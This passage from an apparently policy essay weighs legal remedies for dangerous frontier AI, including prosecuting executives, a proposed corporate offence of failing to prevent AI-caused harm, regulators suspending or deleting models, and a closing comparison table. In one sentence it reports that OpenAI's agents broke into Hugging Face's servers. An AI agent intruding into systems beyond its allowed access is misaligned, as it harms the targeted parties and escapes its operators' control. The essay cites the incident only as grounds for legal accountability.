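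A legislature could make it a crime to release an AI model without a required safety test, and hold the chief executive responsible. This would need a new law, because the state AI laws contain no such crime.

Prison sentences for workplace deaths vary widely. Slabe, who worked on workplace manslaughter laws as a policy adviser in Australia, reports that officers there can face up to 25 years if negligence kills a worker. Under American federal law, an employer who kills a worker by wilfully breaking a safety rule faces at most six months for a first offence. Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of Massey Energy, was sentenced to one year in 2016 for conspiring to break safety rules at a coal mine where an explosion had killed 29 people.

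A long prison sentence after a catastrophe may deter less than a short one for the breach. Suppose the example developer's chief executive were certain to get 25 years if its model caused a pandemic. Taking the precaution that cuts the yearly chance from 0.1 to 0.05 percent would then reduce the executive's expected prison time by less than five days per year. If skipping the precaution carried a six-month sentence and half of the executives who skipped it went to prison, the expected prison time for skipping it would be three months. Like a fine for the breach, the shorter sentence would work on overconfident executives too.

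Civil lawsuits can also target executives. In its case against OpenAI, Florida seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). But companies often insure their executives or pay their legal bills, so the threat of damages usually deters executives less than the threat of prison.

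The main objection to prosecuting individuals is that the wrong people may take the blame. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors tried only one person, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Three railway employees, including the train's driver, stood trial for the deaths at Lac-Mégantic, and a jury acquitted them all. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, prosecutors charged two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter and later dropped those charges.

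The responsible officer doctrine partly avoids this problem because it applies to people with the authority to prevent a violation. Legislators could also require developers to state in advance who is responsible for each decision, as British banks have had to do for their senior managers since 2016. Gluck notes that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. But if the law holds only the named person responsible, a chief executive could give the job to someone with little power, so the duty should stay with whoever can stop a release.

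### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe argues that a person who broke into Hugging Face's servers as OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes, but that no existing offence clearly applies to OpenAI. American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in their jobs and for its benefit, but an AI agent is not an employee.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating an AI system's conduct as its company's conduct. Slabe objects that this approach ignores the quality of the company's safeguards. Most crimes also require a guilty mind, which a court would have to infer from a pattern of harmful conduct, and finding that pattern could be complex and expensive. Slabe proposes a new offence, for which prosecutors would have to prove that:

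- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute;
- the company had developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe adapted this structure from a 2023 British law under which a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

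The defence makes it matter less that developers know more about their models than the state does. The developer would have to show what it had done to make the model safe, so prosecutors would not have to prove what was wrong with a model they don't understand. An American court might question this, since prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. But the Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a state can make defendants prove some defences.

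If the activity is dangerous enough, a legislature could go further and impose strict criminal liability, so that a developer could be convicted whatever precautions it took. Slabe opposes this, though strict liability may be right for damages and for simple breaches such as a late report. The Supreme Court has mostly limited strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. It would also deter useful work, since AI has many more benefits than, say, transporting nuclear waste.

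Slabe says that a responsible developer would have little to worry about. This may be too optimistic while the industry has so few settled standards, because jurors who have just heard about a disaster may think that a reasonable developer would have taken any precaution this one skipped. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by listing precautions that would normally be enough.

If the offence used the $1 billion harm threshold from the state AI laws, it would not cover near misses like the Hugging Face intrusion. A much lower threshold would let a court convict a developer and restrict its models while the damage was still small.

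### Mistakes, misuse and moving abroad

A regulator that knows less than the developer will sometimes suspend a safe model or allow a dangerous one. The judgment can be hard. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much a single technique mattered. Independent verifiers with full access would help, but so few people understand frontier models that many verifiers would probably come from the companies they inspect.

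Officials could also misuse these powers. A government could suspend the models of a company that had criticised it, or spare a company that supplied its army. Established developers could lobby for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers saw the suspension of Anthropic's models as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" over technology that Europe uses.

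The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem with time limits, written reasons, court review and a requirement that the Secretary send every order to Congress. These safeguards would protect a large developer better than a small one. The example developer could survive a 90-day suspension of its best model, which would cost it about $6.2 billion in sales, but a startup with only one model might go bankrupt before it won its case.

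Developers could also move dangerous work to another country. They would find it harder to move their customers, and a government can make safety a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does. But sales conditions don't control models that anyone can download. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that China was getting closer to matching Mythos while continuing to release downloadable models that rivalled some of Anthropic's. If an equally dangerous model is already freely available, suspending an American one does little to protect people. A restriction works best when the model is well ahead of the freely available ones and nobody has copied it yet.

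### Matching the tools to the three events

The table assumes that each tool is legally available and that nobody has copied the model.

| Tool | When it acts | Threshold event | Large disaster | Pandemic-scale event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending or withdrawing a model | Before harm, or to stop it continuing | Often too costly, so block only the dangerous use | Strong | Strong |
| Suspending a licence | Before harm, after a serious breach | Too severe for a single minor breach | Strong | Strong |
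| Deleting a model | Usually after a violation | Rarely necessary | Delays a repeat | Delays a repeat if the developer survives |
| Monitor | After one violation, before the next | Useful | Useful | Useful only if the monitor can get a release stopped |
| Cap on training | Before harm, after a safety failure | Usually excessive | Useful | Useful |
| Splitting off a rival lab | After years in court | Little effect | May increase the risk | May increase the risk |
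| Prosecuting officers for a breach | Before harm | Useful with short sentences | Useful | Useful, including for overconfident managers |
| Prosecuting officers for the disaster | After harm | Adds condemnation to damages | Adds condemnation to damages | Weak deterrent because the chance is so small |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | After harm above the threshold | Strong | Useful for restricting the company afterwards | Too late, unless a smaller incident led to an earlier conviction |
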